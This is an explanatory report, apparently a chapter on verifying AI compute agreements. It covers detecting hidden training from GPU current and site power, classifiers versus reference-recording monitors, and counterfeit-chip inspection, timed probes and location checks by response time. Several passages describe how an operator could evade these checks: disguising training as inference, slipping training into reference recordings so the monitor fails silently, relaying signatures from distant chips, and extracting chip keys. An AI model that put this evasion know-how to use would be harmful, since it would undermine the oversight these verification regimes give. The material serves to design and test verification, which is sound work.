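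Frequent readings also show how power changes over time, which may help to identify the type of work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for training in simulated readings from a whole site, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) looks for it in the current supplied to a real GPU. Neither method estimates the number of operations.

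## Recognising training from the pattern of electrical current

A power reading gives only a rough count of operations, but the way the current rises and falls can show whether a chip is training a model at all.

### Why training leaves a pattern

Each training step runs a forward pass and a backward pass, then updates the parameters. The two passes consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, which keep the chip's arithmetic circuits busy. The update does very little arithmetic on each parameter but has to fetch it from memory and write it back, so the arithmetic circuits are mostly idle and the power dips briefly until the next step begins. Inference has no backward pass or update.

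The power draw of a large training run has a second, slower cycle. The chips have to exchange and combine their corrections after every step, and they draw less power during the exchange. In a simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, based on published measurements, the cycle repeats about once a second, computing takes up 55–80% of it, and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. Because all the chips pause together, the cycle is visible in the power draw of a whole building.

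When Kimpson and colleagues trained on a single A100, which had no other chips to exchange corrections with, the chip's own power readings varied by only about 0.4% over the training cycle. These readings are slow and probably average out much of the dip, so a faster instrument should show a larger one.

### The current probe

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a Rogowski probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a chip of the same generation as the H100. A changing current in the cables produces a changing magnetic field, which creates a voltage in the probe's coil. The probe needs no electrical connection to the chip, and the operator's software cannot alter its reading.

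The probe does not respond to changes slower than 34 cycles per second, so it cannot measure steady current or total energy, and a verifier could not use it to calculate β. It still detects the update, because the rapid ripple in the current weakens when the arithmetic circuits go idle.

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded the current for five seconds at a time, taking nearly ten million readings a second, and reduced each recording to 30 numbers, called features. Fourteen give the share of the signal in successive frequency bands, and eight more describe the overall shape of the spectrum. The other eight describe how the signal changes over time, such as how regularly it repeats and how much of the time it is quiet. None depends on the absolute strength of the current. Almost all of the signal lay below 20,000 Hz. Keeping only one reading in 256 lowered the accuracy of the final method by about two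 percentage points, so a much slower instrument would be nearly as accurate.

### Learning what training looks like

The 930 recordings cover 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Each model ran inference and three kinds of training, ten times each. The remaining recordings are of 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. Gargiulo and Kulp used the recordings to fit a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. It first separates AI from non-AI work, then training from inference. It was right 97% of the time on models left out of the data used to fit it. Labelling every recording as training would have been right 55% of the time.

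The inference recordings are less varied than that figure suggests, because they cover only prompt processing. A real service also generates text, which loads the chip differently.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested much more hardware but used on-chip telemetry instead of a probe. They read nine quantities once a second, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use, in 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Their classifier was right about 98% of the time. When they left one type of GPU out of the classifier's training examples, it still classified undisguised work on that type with at least 99.4% accuracy. This is encouraging for probes that measure current, since the studies that used them tested only the H200.

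The classifier also labelled 3.06% of non-training windows as training. A chip observed all day produces 2,880 separate 30-second windows, so an honest operator could expect about 88 false flags per chip per day. The errors probably cluster in particular workloads, in which case some operators would have far more and others almost none. The verifier can raise the threshold for a flag, but will then miss more training.

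Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if special hardware stops the operator from falsifying the telemetry, for example by replaying old readings from permitted work.

### Disguised training and its cost

Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of training disguised as inference in four ways, labelled A to D here. The table gives the share they detected, with ranges that reflect differences between the 17 models.

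| Disguise | Classifier with no examples of disguise | Classifier with examples of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% |
| B | 74–92% | 100% |
| C | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| D | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| D, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

The added rule looks for the update directly. It calculates

dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average / median)

where both figures are for the strength of the signal within one recording. Steady work gives a value near 0, and recordings with disguise D typically gave about 0.68. If the dip is deep enough and its frequencies are typical of an update, the rule changes the label from inference to training.

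The 98% calls for some caution because Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rule specifically to catch disguise D. The 48–88% is a better guide to how the classifier would do against a disguise nobody had anticipated. They also set the rule's threshold so that it would add no false alarms on the recordings they already had, but when they set it on some recordings and tested it on others, it added some.

Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise. Their figure of 98% includes disguises the classifier had already seen. On unfamiliar disguises, the classifier averaged 95.2%, or 92.2% when those designed with knowledge of the classifier are included. (Gargiulo and Kulp mistakenly give 98.2% as the average for unfamiliar disguises.) In the hardest case, the classifier detected only 42.6%. It did best on training spread over several GPUs, where it detected at least 99.6% of cases for every disguise,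 though the largest machine had only eight GPUs.

Rahman and Tajdari ran the contest in five rounds. In each, new disguises got past the classifier at least some of the time, but it caught every one after the researchers added examples of those disguises to its training data. In the final round, they let the evader study the classifier's internal workings, and the evader avoided detection up to 94% of the time. They call this a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer stealing the classifier from a regulator. But an operator might gain the same knowledge without theft. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides vet the monitoring devices so that neither suspects espionage, and an operator who has vetted a device may know exactly how it classifies activity.

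Disguising training cut its speed by 28% to 69% in the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown, so the same training would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as much chip time. An operator with idle chips might accept that for a small run. Tripling the length of a run that already needs most of the operator's chips for months would be much harder to accept, and it would give the verifier three times as long to notice the run.

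Disguises can also show up in the power drawn by parts of the computer other than the GPU. Rahman and Tajdari ran 49 workloads on a desktop computer with a meter at the wall socket. Those other parts drew 68–80 W during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180–230 W under some of the disguises. The GPU's own telemetry could not show this increase.

They argue more generally that energy use is the only thing an evader cannot hide, because training takes three times as many operations per token as inference. This helps a verifier only if they know how many tokens the chip processed. Otherwise, the operator can train on fewer tokens and use no more energy than the declared inference would.

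### Recording permitted work instead

Both studies start from examples of training. Scher and Thiergart describe an alternative in which the verifier gets temporary access to the operator's chips, records the permitted work, and afterwards flags anything that departs from those recordings. The verifier doesn't have to anticipate how training might be disguised. Hidden training would have to look like the particular work the operator declared, which is harder than looking unlike training.

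Kimpson tested this on an H200 with the same type of probe, using 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared activities were processing prompts, generating text and idling. The detection method, an isolation forest, repeatedly splits the recordings at random values of their features. A five-second window that is unlike the others is separated from them after only a few splits and gets a high score. The threshold is set so that 5% of windows in a separate set of declared recordings exceed it, and the alarm starts when three of five successive windows score above it.

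The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within work declared as inference, although it had no examples of training. The episodes lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, and the median delay before an alarm was 3 seconds. In 47 cases the alarm was already on when the episode began, presumably because of the previous episode, so the other 141 are better evidence.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It spent the other 28.5 minutes generating text, and the monitor raised no alarms in that time. When a test of *t* hours produces no alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*t* per hour (at 95% confidence), which is 6.3 per hour for the text generation. Even at one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour, far more than inspectors could investigate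 one by one.

Kimpson also fitted a classifier to examples of training from the same chip. It too detected all 188 episodes, with three false alarms during the text generation. The reference check was therefore hardly better than the classifier at detecting training, and its main advantage is that it needs no examples of training.

In exchange, its alarms are less informative, because an alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared, which might be harmless. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work, while the classifier raised no alarm. The monitor also flagged a run that performed the computations of training but discarded every update. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but does not by itself establish a violation.

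Classifiers also have trouble with unfamiliar permitted work. Kimpson fitted classifiers to Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings and applied them to the new recordings. The classifier fitted with examples of disguise labelled all the declared prompt reading as training. The one fitted without them labelled only 2.4% of it as training, but missed the best-hidden training run completely. Differences in processing may explain some of this, since Kimpson reached only 91% accuracy on the original recordings instead of 97%. But a verifier who bought either classifier would have had no warning of how it would fail.

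Training can also serve as the reference. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* describes a check fitted only to the training of Llama models. The training of Qwen models, a different family, was similar to this reference, while inference and the training of an image model were less similar. Such a check would suit an operator who has to show that declared training took place.

### When the reference is wrong

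Kimpson's check uses declared recordings both to learn what the work looks like and to set the threshold. A mistake in either step can invalidate the check, and the verifier may not notice.

| Declared work in the reference | Hidden training | Declared work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything declared | All 188 episodes caught | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | None |
| Text generation only | Alarm already on in 164 of 188 episodes | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
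| Text generation for learning, with idle added for the threshold | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms | Silent |

In the loud case, idle chips were unfamiliar to the monitor, so it flagged them as suspicious. An alarm that is almost always on is useless, but it at least shows the verifier that something is wrong. In the silent case, the idle recordings were just as unfamiliar and also scored high, but they helped set the alarm threshold. This raised the threshold above the scores of hidden training, so nothing set off the alarm and the verifier would see the same result as with an honest operator.

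An operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by training while the verifier makes the reference recordings. Kimpson added training to the roughly 28 minutes of recordings that set the threshold, and a minute and a half was enough to reduce detection of the best-hidden run from 100% to zero. This happened because a minute and a half is about 5% of the total, and the rule places the threshold at the score that 5% of the recordings exceed. Once training makes up that share, the threshold lies among the scores of training itself. When training made up 7% of the recordings used for learning, the monitor also stopped flagging ordinary training of the same kind.

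The verifier can test the monitor by running work that it knows to be training. A monitor with a complete reference flagged 100% of this known training, while the silent one in the table flagged 0.17%, so a single test would have exposed the silent one. The test is less useful against deliberate corruption. When the threshold recordings contained just enough training to hide the best-hidden run, the monitor still flagged over 99% of ordinary training, so it would have passed the test but missed that run. A gold dealer who checked a 10 mg balance with a gilded copper coin would be misled in the same way, because the balance would catch the copper but still miss most tungsten. The test therefore needs known training that resembles declared work as closely as the hidden training would.

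References go out of date even when they are recorded honestly. One taken from four minutes of text generation flagged 11% of the rest of the same run and 29% of the same work on other days. Recordings from several days gave a much steadier result, with only 5 of 850 windows of text generation flagged. However, all the declared work came from one small model, and a company serving many models to changing numbers of users would have much more to record.

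### Attributes and templates in warhead verification

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same choice. If a future treaty limited the number of warheads, inspectors would have to confirm that an object in a closed container is a real warhead without learning its design. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, describe two approaches. The attribute approach checks for properties that warheads have in common. For example, a system built in Russia with American support checked for more than 2 kg of plutonium, with less than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239. The template approach compares the object's radiation with a recording from a warhead already accepted as genuine, called the "golden warhead".

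Attributes correspond roughly to a classifier, and templates to reference recordings. A template can be as simple as the 16 numbers an American system used to identify warhead components, according to *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020). Kimpson's check uses 25. Yan and Glaser report that specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat and best suited to many items of the same type, and attributes better suited to a mixed collection. By the same reasoning, reference recordings would suit a data centre that runs a few standard services, and a classifier would suit a cloud company whose customers run whatever they like.

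Warhead templates have the same weakness as reference recordings, because if a template is taken from a fake, other fakes would pass. Yan and Glaser call the authenticity of the golden warhead, the one used to make the template, the most fundamental challenge. The usual answer is to choose that warhead at random. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) suggests taking one from a deployed missile during a surprise visit, because a country that depends on its missiles for deterrence will have put real warheads on them.

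The comparison fails here because a country that put fake warheads on its missiles would weaken its own defence, while an operator that trains during a reference recording loses nothing and gains some training. A surprise visit would therefore not guarantee a recording free of training. The verifier would have to prevent training while recording, as Kimpson recommends, or record the permitted work on the verifier's own hardware, as Baker and colleagues suggest. The operator could not corrupt recordings made on the verifier's hardware, but they would have to match chips in another building, and Kimpson's recordings did not even carry over well from one day to the next.

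The radiation from a warhead could reveal its design, and Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that recovered the structure of AI models from similar physical signals. Warhead researchers have made more progress on protecting such secrets. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), a mask of unknown composition scrambles the measurements of both the template and the object, so inspectors can compare the two without learning what is inside either.

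### From one chip to a whole site

Frontier training uses thousands of chips, but the current-probe studies used one chip at a time and models small enough to fit on it. Kimpson's had only 168 million parameters. Neither study included an operator who adjusted a disguise in response to the detector, and Kimpson didn't test disguise D, which Gargiulo and Kulp had the most trouble with.

Only simulations are available for a whole site. Kimpson and colleagues searched five-minute stretches of simulated power readings for the once-a-second cycle of a large training run. When the operator did not hide the training, they detected at least 96% of it, with false alarms in 1% of the stretches without training. The meter needs to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one-second averaging, which can cancel out a whole cycle, the detection rate fell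 to about a third.

A verifier watching for a day can combine the evidence from many stretches. For each one, Kimpson and colleagues calculate *p*, the share of training-free stretches that look at least as much like training, and convert it to

evidence = 1 / (2√*p*)

They multiply these values together and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000. When no training is taking place, the values average about 1, and the chance of ever reaching 1,000 is at most about one in a thousand, provided the stretches are independent. A stretch in the top 1% counts as 5, so five in a row, lasting 25 minutes in total, would set off the alarm.

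Only one of the eight types of disguise tested hid much from this method. Its strongest form hid 73% of the five-minute stretches, but the combined test still caught 87% of those runs within a day. In an experiment with a 30-million-parameter model, training disguised this way took 93% more computation to reach the same result, and a less effective form took 267% more. The increase might be quite different for a frontier model.

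Innocent work can have a similar rhythm, particularly when an operator processes large batches of requests on a regular schedule. The A100's power management also produces a slow oscillation, but this should matter less at a large site. The oscillations of separate chips are not in step, so their sum grows only with the square root of the number of chips, while the signal from synchronised training grows in direct proportion. With 10,000 chips, the training signal would be 100 times stronger relative to the oscillations than with one chip. Equipment that smooths the load for the electricity grid could remove the training cycle from the measured current, and the verifier would then have to put its meter between that equipment and the chips.

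The simulated inference is the least certain part, because Kimpson and colleagues designed it themselves and had no site measurements to compare it with. The method also detects permitted training, such as small fine-tuning jobs, and cannot measure the size of the training run that produced a signal.

Measuring closer to the chips would avoid some of these problems, but Baker and colleagues estimate that one sensor per chip would require making and installing millions of devices. They suggest one per server rack as a cheaper, less precise option. Kimpson did not test a probe on several GPUs at once, so it isn't known how easily hidden training on one chip could be detected from the current of a whole rack.

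## Testing whether a chip is what its label says

Chip models differ in their energy per operation and pattern of current, so a power or current test can give the wrong result if the chip is falsely labelled. False labels are a familiar problem in the electronics trade. *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits* (Guin, Huang and colleagues, 2014) cites an estimate that counterfeits make up around 1% of semiconductor sales.

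### Ways to fake a chip

Most counterfeiters start with a real chip. Some take used chips off old circuit boards and sell them as new. Others replace a chip's markings with those of a better grade. According to Guin and colleagues, these two practices account for more than 80% of incidents. Less often, somebody sells chips that a factory made beyond its customer's order, or chips that failed the factory's tests. Counterfeiters also copy designs, forge certificates and tamper with a chip's circuits or software.

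A verifier of AI compute has different concerns from a buyer of parts. Recycling hardly matters to the verifier, because a used H100 can do much the same work as a new one. Surplus chips matter a lot, because they can work as well as any others but be missing from the maker's sales records. Relabelling also matters. An operator might move its H100s to a secret site and leave weaker chips with H100 labels at the declared one. It might also label powerful chips as weak ones to understate its capacity.

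### Inspecting the part

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes AS6171, a standard for detecting counterfeit parts. It sets a different sequence of tests for each of five risk levels, according to *AS6171 Comparison to AS6081* (2017), a white paper from the test laboratory ACT. The table lists the main inspections. The die is the piece of silicon inside the chip's package.

| Inspection | What it can show | Does the part survive? | Time or cost |
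|---|---|---|---|
| Visual, under 10× magnification | Old markings under new ones, scratches, solder residue | Yes, unless the inspector uses solvents or a blade | Quick enough for every part |
| X-ray | Wrong, missing or cracked die, broken wires | Yes, for most parts | Quick, even for many parts |
| Acoustic microscopy | Cracks, voids, separated layers, sanding marks | Yes | Needs immersion in water or alcohol |
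| Electron microscopy | Fine surface texture | Yes, if the package stays closed | Up to several hours per part |
| Opening the package | The die itself | No | The part itself |
| Electrical tests | Wrong speed, memory or current | Usually | Among the most expensive for complex chips |

The visual inspection in SAE International's *AS6171/2A Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by External Visual Inspection* (2017) includes weighing and measuring the part, which are also the first checks on a gold coin. Inspectors then look for signs that the part has been resurfaced. They rub the package with acetone, or heat it in a stronger solvent for up to 45 minutes, to dissolve any false coating. Some counterfeiters responded by using a clear coat that resists solvents, so the standard also has inspectors scrape the surface with a blade.

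Inspectors can X-ray a chip to see the size of the die and the wiring around it, then compare the image with one of a known genuine part. Acoustic microscopy uses ultrasound, typically above 10 MHz, to find internal flaws that may mean someone has altered, mishandled or already used the part, according to SAE International's *AS6171/6 Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Acoustic Microscopy* (2016). Opening the package gives the most direct view of the die, but it could destroy a data-centre accelerator worth tens of thousands of dollars.

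These methods suit cheap parts that arrive in batches. NTS, another test laboratory, puts the cost of screening a typical batch of under 200 parts at $800 to $2,000. But *Counterfeit Detection and Avoidance* (2021), a set of lecture slides, gives a test time of several hours per part, which limits laboratories to testing samples. Accelerators also sit under heat sinks in working servers, so an inspector would first have to take them out of service.

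A genuine chip with a false history is hard to detect with external tests. *Silicon Dating* (2020) points out that simple ones miss recycled chips because the original manufacturer built the chips to its own specifications. ACT recommends electrical tests for salvaged dies and factory rejects, while the lecture slides call the usual ones too simple to detect counterfeits. Both may be right, since the minimum under AS6171 is steady-current measurements at 25 °C, which can expose a damaged chip but would reveal little about how fast a GPU multiplies matrices.

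Speed matters because different products can contain the same die design. Nvidia used one design for the H100, the H800 and the H20 (a slower chip for the Chinese market) and disabled different parts of it in each. An X-ray could distinguish any of them from an A100 but probably not from one another.

Electrical tests can also detect wear, because transistors slow down with use. In a simulation that Guin and colleagues describe, signals along one circuit path took about 10% longer after a year of use and 17% longer after four. In another study they cite, researchers took 49 measurements on each of 313 processors before and after artificial ageing, and a classifier separated new chips from aged ones without error. A verifier might use such tests to check a claim that chips had been in storage. They would be a poor way to measure how long a chip had been in use, since most of the slowing happens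 early. Large differences between new chips can also hide the effect of wear.

### Fake graphics cards in 2026

Recent cases involve cruder fakes. In October, a Russian specialist examined a supposed RTX 4090, an Nvidia gaming card, that someone had bought without a cooler for about €320. HardverFokusz.hu's *Hamis GeForce RTX 4090 kártyát lepleztek le* (2026) reports that the chip had RTX 4090 markings, but its base was the wrong colour, the memory was an inferior type, and the design probably came from the older RTX 3090 Ti. Tom's Hardware's *Buyer pays $350 for broken RTX 4090 project* calls the die a realistic fake and the board a dummy, so it is unclear whether the card ever worked.

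TechSpot's *Scammers are selling fake RTX 4090 graphics cards with plastic GPU dies* (2026) reports that a Chinese hardware dealer said in June that he had bought a counterfeit RTX 4090. *Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die* (Nasir, 2026) reports that the card cost $222, had no working memory and was marked with production dates in 2030. TweakTown's *Redditor buys RTX 5090 for around $4,000 from Amazon* (2026) describes a used card, sold for $4,193, that arrived in September without its GPU or circuit board.

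These are all gaming cards, so they are weak evidence about data centres. The buyers would also have discovered the fraud as soon as they tried to use the cards. Such a card could fool an inspector who only counted labels in a server rack, but an operator who expected the inspector to switch it on would need a substitute that worked.

### Tasks with a time limit

A verifier can test a working chip by giving it a task that only the declared model could finish in time. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes four such tasks, called probes. They are mainly meant to detect whether a GPU is busy with other work, without the verifier having to trust the GPU or the computer that controls it. Each task includes a fresh random number, so the operator cannot prepare the answer in advance. The experiments used an H100 and a T4, a small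 Nvidia data-centre chip from 2018.

**Parallel proof-of-work.** The operator has to find an input that a hash function turns into a number below a set target. The output is unpredictable, so the chip has to try many inputs, using thousands of threads at once. The verifier can check the answer with a single hash. Monfared and colleagues chose a hash function that needs a lot of memory because ordinary processors and specialised hashing chips run such functions inefficiently. Answers took longer when the same T4 was also running a language model, and a 7-billion-parameter model delayed them more than a 1.1-billion-parameter one.

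However, the time to find an answer depends heavily on luck. Its standard deviation is as large as its average, so a verifier has to average the times for many answers. Suppose the verifier times 20 answers, about the minimum that Monfared and colleagues recommend, and sets a limit on their average time that 5% of correctly labeled chips would exceed. A chip running at half the expected speed would have a 93% chance of failing, but one running at 90% of the expected speed would have only a 13% chance. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 1,000 answers.

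In a sequential delay function, the chip squares a number, keeps the remainder after dividing by a very large number N, and repeats this many times. Each step needs the previous result, so extra processors can't shorten the chain. On the T4, the researchers ran up to 256 chains at once, each about a million steps long, and the times varied much less than those for proof-of-work. A verifier can also add chains until the total time starts to rise. This shows roughly how many chains the chip can process in parallel, which could reveal a smaller chip.

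The squaring runs on the GPU's general-purpose cores, so it slows down when other work is using them. Most of the arithmetic in training runs on separate matrix units, called tensor cores, so this probe is less suited to detecting it. The verifier must also keep the two prime factors of N secret, because an operator who knew them could skip most of the steps.

The matrix multiplication probe uses the tensor cores directly. The H100 had to multiply two 32,768 × 32,768 matrices, which takes 2 × 32,768³, or about 7 × 10^13, operations. Language models running on the same chip delayed the answers, and larger models delayed them more.

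The verifier can check a matrix multiplication without repeating it. If the operator claims that A × B = C, the verifier picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and checks whether A(Br) equals Cr. A wrong C passes each check with a probability of at most one half, so it passes five with a probability of at most 1 in 32. Five checks take about 1/2,000 of the work of repeating the multiplication. Tensor cores normally round their results, so A(Br) and Cr may differ slightly even when the operator is honest, and the verifier has to allow a small tolerance. If the tolerance is too large, an operator could use a faster, less precise number format and still pass.

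**Memory residency.** The verifier fills much of the GPU's own memory with random data and later, at an unpredictable moment, asks for a hash that depends on that data. If the operator has moved the data to the server's ordinary memory to free up space, the chip has to fetch it over a much slower link. With 60 GB of data on an H100, this fetching added more than 350 milliseconds, and response times with and without it were easy to tell apart in 550 tests. When the researchers ran a 72-billion-parameter model that did not fit in the remaining GPU memory, some of the test data spilled into the server's memory and the responses to the verifier slowed down.

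The residency probe used almost no extra power and hardly slowed permitted work, whereas the other three took computing time from that work when they ran continuously. But the residency probe occupied 60 GB of memory on a chip that typically has 80 GB, so few operators would accept it as a permanent measure.

Monfared and colleagues did not set pass marks, measure error rates, or try to pass off a weaker chip as a stronger one. Their results are stronger evidence that the probes respond to load than that the probes can identify a chip.

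### An example from published specifications

Published specifications give an idea of how well the probes could identify a chip. The shortest possible time to read a set of data is

time = amount of data / memory bandwidth

Nvidia gives the H100's bandwidth as 3,350 GB per second, so reading 60 GB takes at least 18 milliseconds. Reading the same amount from the server's memory, over a link of about 64 GB per second, would take about 940 milliseconds. The measured gap of just over 350 milliseconds is well below the difference between these two times, so the formula probably does not describe the actual test exactly. A verifier should therefore set the time limit by testing a chip known to be genuine, as a gold buyer does by weighing a coin of known origin.

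Differences between chip models are smaller than the difference between the two kinds of memory, but repeating the task makes them easier to measure. The table gives the shortest possible times for reading 60 GB 100 times and for running 100 of the matrix multiplications, based on Nvidia's published peak rates.

| Chip | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 100 readings | 16-bit peak (10^12 operations/s) | 100 multiplications |
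|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 2,039 | 2.9 s | 312 | 22.6 s |
| H100 | 3,350 | 1.8 s | 989 | 7.1 s |
| H20 | 4,000 | 1.5 s | 148 | 47.5 s |
| B200 | 8,000 | 0.75 s | 2,250 | 3.1 s |

Suppose an operator declares H100s, and the verifier allows 2.3 seconds for the readings and 10 seconds for the multiplications. A real H100 would pass if it reached 78% of its published bandwidth and 71% of its peak arithmetic rate. An A100 would fail both tests even at its full published speed. An H20 has faster memory than an H100, so it would pass the memory test, much as tungsten passes the density test for gold. But the H20 would fail the multiplication test by a wide margin.

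An operator could also combine weak chips, such as three A100s, to pass as one H100. By sharing the multiplications, the three could finish in about 7.5 seconds, plus the time to exchange data. To prevent this, the verifier can test all the declared chips at the same time, so that none is free to help another. The verifier can also give each chip its own data for the residency probe, because an 80 GB chip cannot hold two different 60 GB sets.

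### Slow answers from a fast chip

A time limit shows only that the hardware is at least as fast as the operator declared. An operator with a B200 can label it an A100, finish the 100 multiplications in 3.1 seconds and hold back the answer until 22.6 seconds have passed. An operator with a real A100 can't pass it off as a B200, because the chip can't run that fast.

The B200 could also spend the remaining 19.5 seconds on undeclared work. At peak rates, 10,000 B200s declared as A100s would provide hidden capacity equal to about 62,000 more A100s. Timed tests therefore help catch an operator that has removed good chips from a declared site, but not one that understates what its chips can do.

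X-rays can reveal an A100 labelled as a B200 or a B200 labelled as an A100, since the two chips look different. Rounding errors in a chip's calculations may also help identify it, because they depend partly on the order in which the chip adds numbers. Monfared and colleagues propose using these errors as a fingerprint, citing earlier research which found that they differ between GPU models but not between two GPUs of the same model. An operator passing off a B200 as an A100 would have to reproduce the A100's rounding. Doing so in software would be slow, but a B200 has about seven times the A100's peak speed, so it may still be fast enough. The researchers did not test this, and they describe the fingerprint as an additional check, not a secure way of identifying the hardware.

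### Certificates and manufacturing variation

A chip's maker can give it an identity that a verifier can check without measuring its speed. At the factory, the maker stores a secret key in the chip and signs a certificate that links the matching public key to a model and serial number. The verifier later sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the verifier checks the signature against the certificate. A B200 has no A100 key, so it could not pass as an A100 by delaying its answer.

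A valid signature proves that a key the maker certified produced the answer, but not that the chip holding the key is the one in the rack. An operator could pass the verifier's number to a real A100 elsewhere and send back that chip's signature, although a strict time limit can restrict how far away the chip is. If someone extracts a key, they can copy it into any number of fakes, all with the same serial number. The parties also have to trust the maker, which could be a problem in an agreement between rival countries if the maker is in one of them.

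Manufacturing variations can identify a chip without a stored key that someone could copy. Even chips from the same production line have tiny differences that affect how quickly signals travel through them. A circuit called a physical unclonable function turns these differences into responses specific to one chip. The maker records some of the responses at the factory, and a verifier can later check whether the chip still produces them. Temperature and wear change the responses slightly, so the comparison has to allow some error.

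A match proves that the chip is the same piece of silicon the maker recorded. A surplus chip that was never recorded has no entry to match, just as an unrecorded gold bar has no surface fingerprint on file. Neither a certificate nor a fingerprint shows what work the chip is doing.

Both methods also have to withstand an operator who may keep the chips in its own building for years. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues write in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) that hardware checks will need strong protection against tampering, possibly by attackers with the resources of a state. Chip makers generally exclude advanced physical attacks from their security guarantees.

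## Checking where chips are and how much computing a site can hold

A genuine chip can be in a country where its operator claims to have none, much as the kilobars with forged Swiss stamps were real gold with a false history. A site can also hold more chips than its operator declares. Physical limits can help a verifier with both problems. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply from a chip shows that it is nearby. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a data centre's cooling equipment limits how many can run inside.

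### Distance from response time

To check a location, the verifier installs a server, called a landmark, at a known place. The landmark asks the chip to sign a random number with its secret key, as in a certificate check, and times the reply. The signal has to travel there and back, so

greatest distance = signal speed × response time / 2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and 200 km in optical fibre. A reply within 10 ms therefore puts the chip within 1,500 km of the landmark, or within 1,000 km if the signal went through fibre. The 10 ms includes the time the chip takes to sign its reply, so the true distance is shorter.

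An operator can delay the reply by holding it back or sending it by a longer route, but cannot remove the travel time. The test can therefore confirm that a chip is near the landmark, but not that it is far away.

Honest replies can be slow too. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is the standard early account of the method. It reports an average response time of 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. At the speed of light in fibre, a 356 ms round trip allows a distance of up to 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are that far apart, so the reply would not rule out any location.

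### Tokyo or Shanghai

Brass and Aarne give the example of a Japanese company that buys a chip for a data centre in Tokyo, where the nearest landmark is in Osaka. Measured one-way network times to Osaka were 4.665 ms from Tokyo and 24.24 ms from Shanghai. At fibre speed, a signal could travel at most 933 km in the first time and 4,848 km in the second. The Tokyo time rules out China, but a verifier who received the Shanghai time would investigate because the chip could be in China.

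The result depends on the assumed signal speed. If the operator might have a radio or laser link, the verifier has to use the speed of light in a vacuum, and the limit for the Tokyo chip rises to 1,400 km. Shanghai is about 1,370 km from Osaka, so the honest chip could no longer prove that it wasn't in Shanghai. Brass and Aarne suspect that assuming the vacuum speed would fail to clear more than half of honestly located chips. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem for this chip.

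An operator can also lease dark fibre, which is spare cable without other traffic. This shortens response times by avoiding congestion and detours. The shorter times can mislead a verifier who estimates distance from typical internet delays, but the signal still cannot travel faster than 200 km per millisecond.

Even a small error matters near a border. Kaliningrad, in Russia, is roughly 100 km from Gdansk, in Poland, so at fibre speed a landmark in Gdansk would need a reply within 1 ms to rule out Kaliningrad. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that internet providers could supply maps of their networks as a further check in such places.

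Satellite positioning is far more precise, with errors of 3 to 100 metres, but Brass and Aarne cite researchers who faked the signal with about $200 of equipment. The signal may also be too weak inside a data centre.

### Stolen keys and silent chips

Response time shows only how far away the secret key is. An operator who extracts the key from a chip can put the key in a cheap computer beside the Tokyo landmark and run the chip in Shanghai. More precise timing would not expose this. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying the chip by its physical peculiarities. The method recognised up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests.

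The landmarks are another weak point. Brass and Aarne cite research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift a chip's apparent position by about 700 km.

A chip that does not reply may be in China, but it may also be broken or in storage. Brass and Aarne recommend a central registry of each chip's owner and declared location, so that the verifier at least knows which replies are missing. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that the method cannot detect a diversion during shipping, before anyone has connected the chips. They suggest also asking owners to send particular chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours, which would work even for chips that are switched off.

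### Nvidia's location software

Brass and Aarne expected a basic system, with a few dozen landmarks at most, to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimated $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks, plus up to $1 million to develop the chip software. Both estimates are small compared with the value of the chips.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University compared five kinds of location check. CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise described the results in an interview with Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?* Only response-time checks and physical inspections met all four of CSET's criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than response-time checks did. That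 result depends on the costs and detection rates the researchers assumed, and Feldgoise says response-time checks still have serious limitations.

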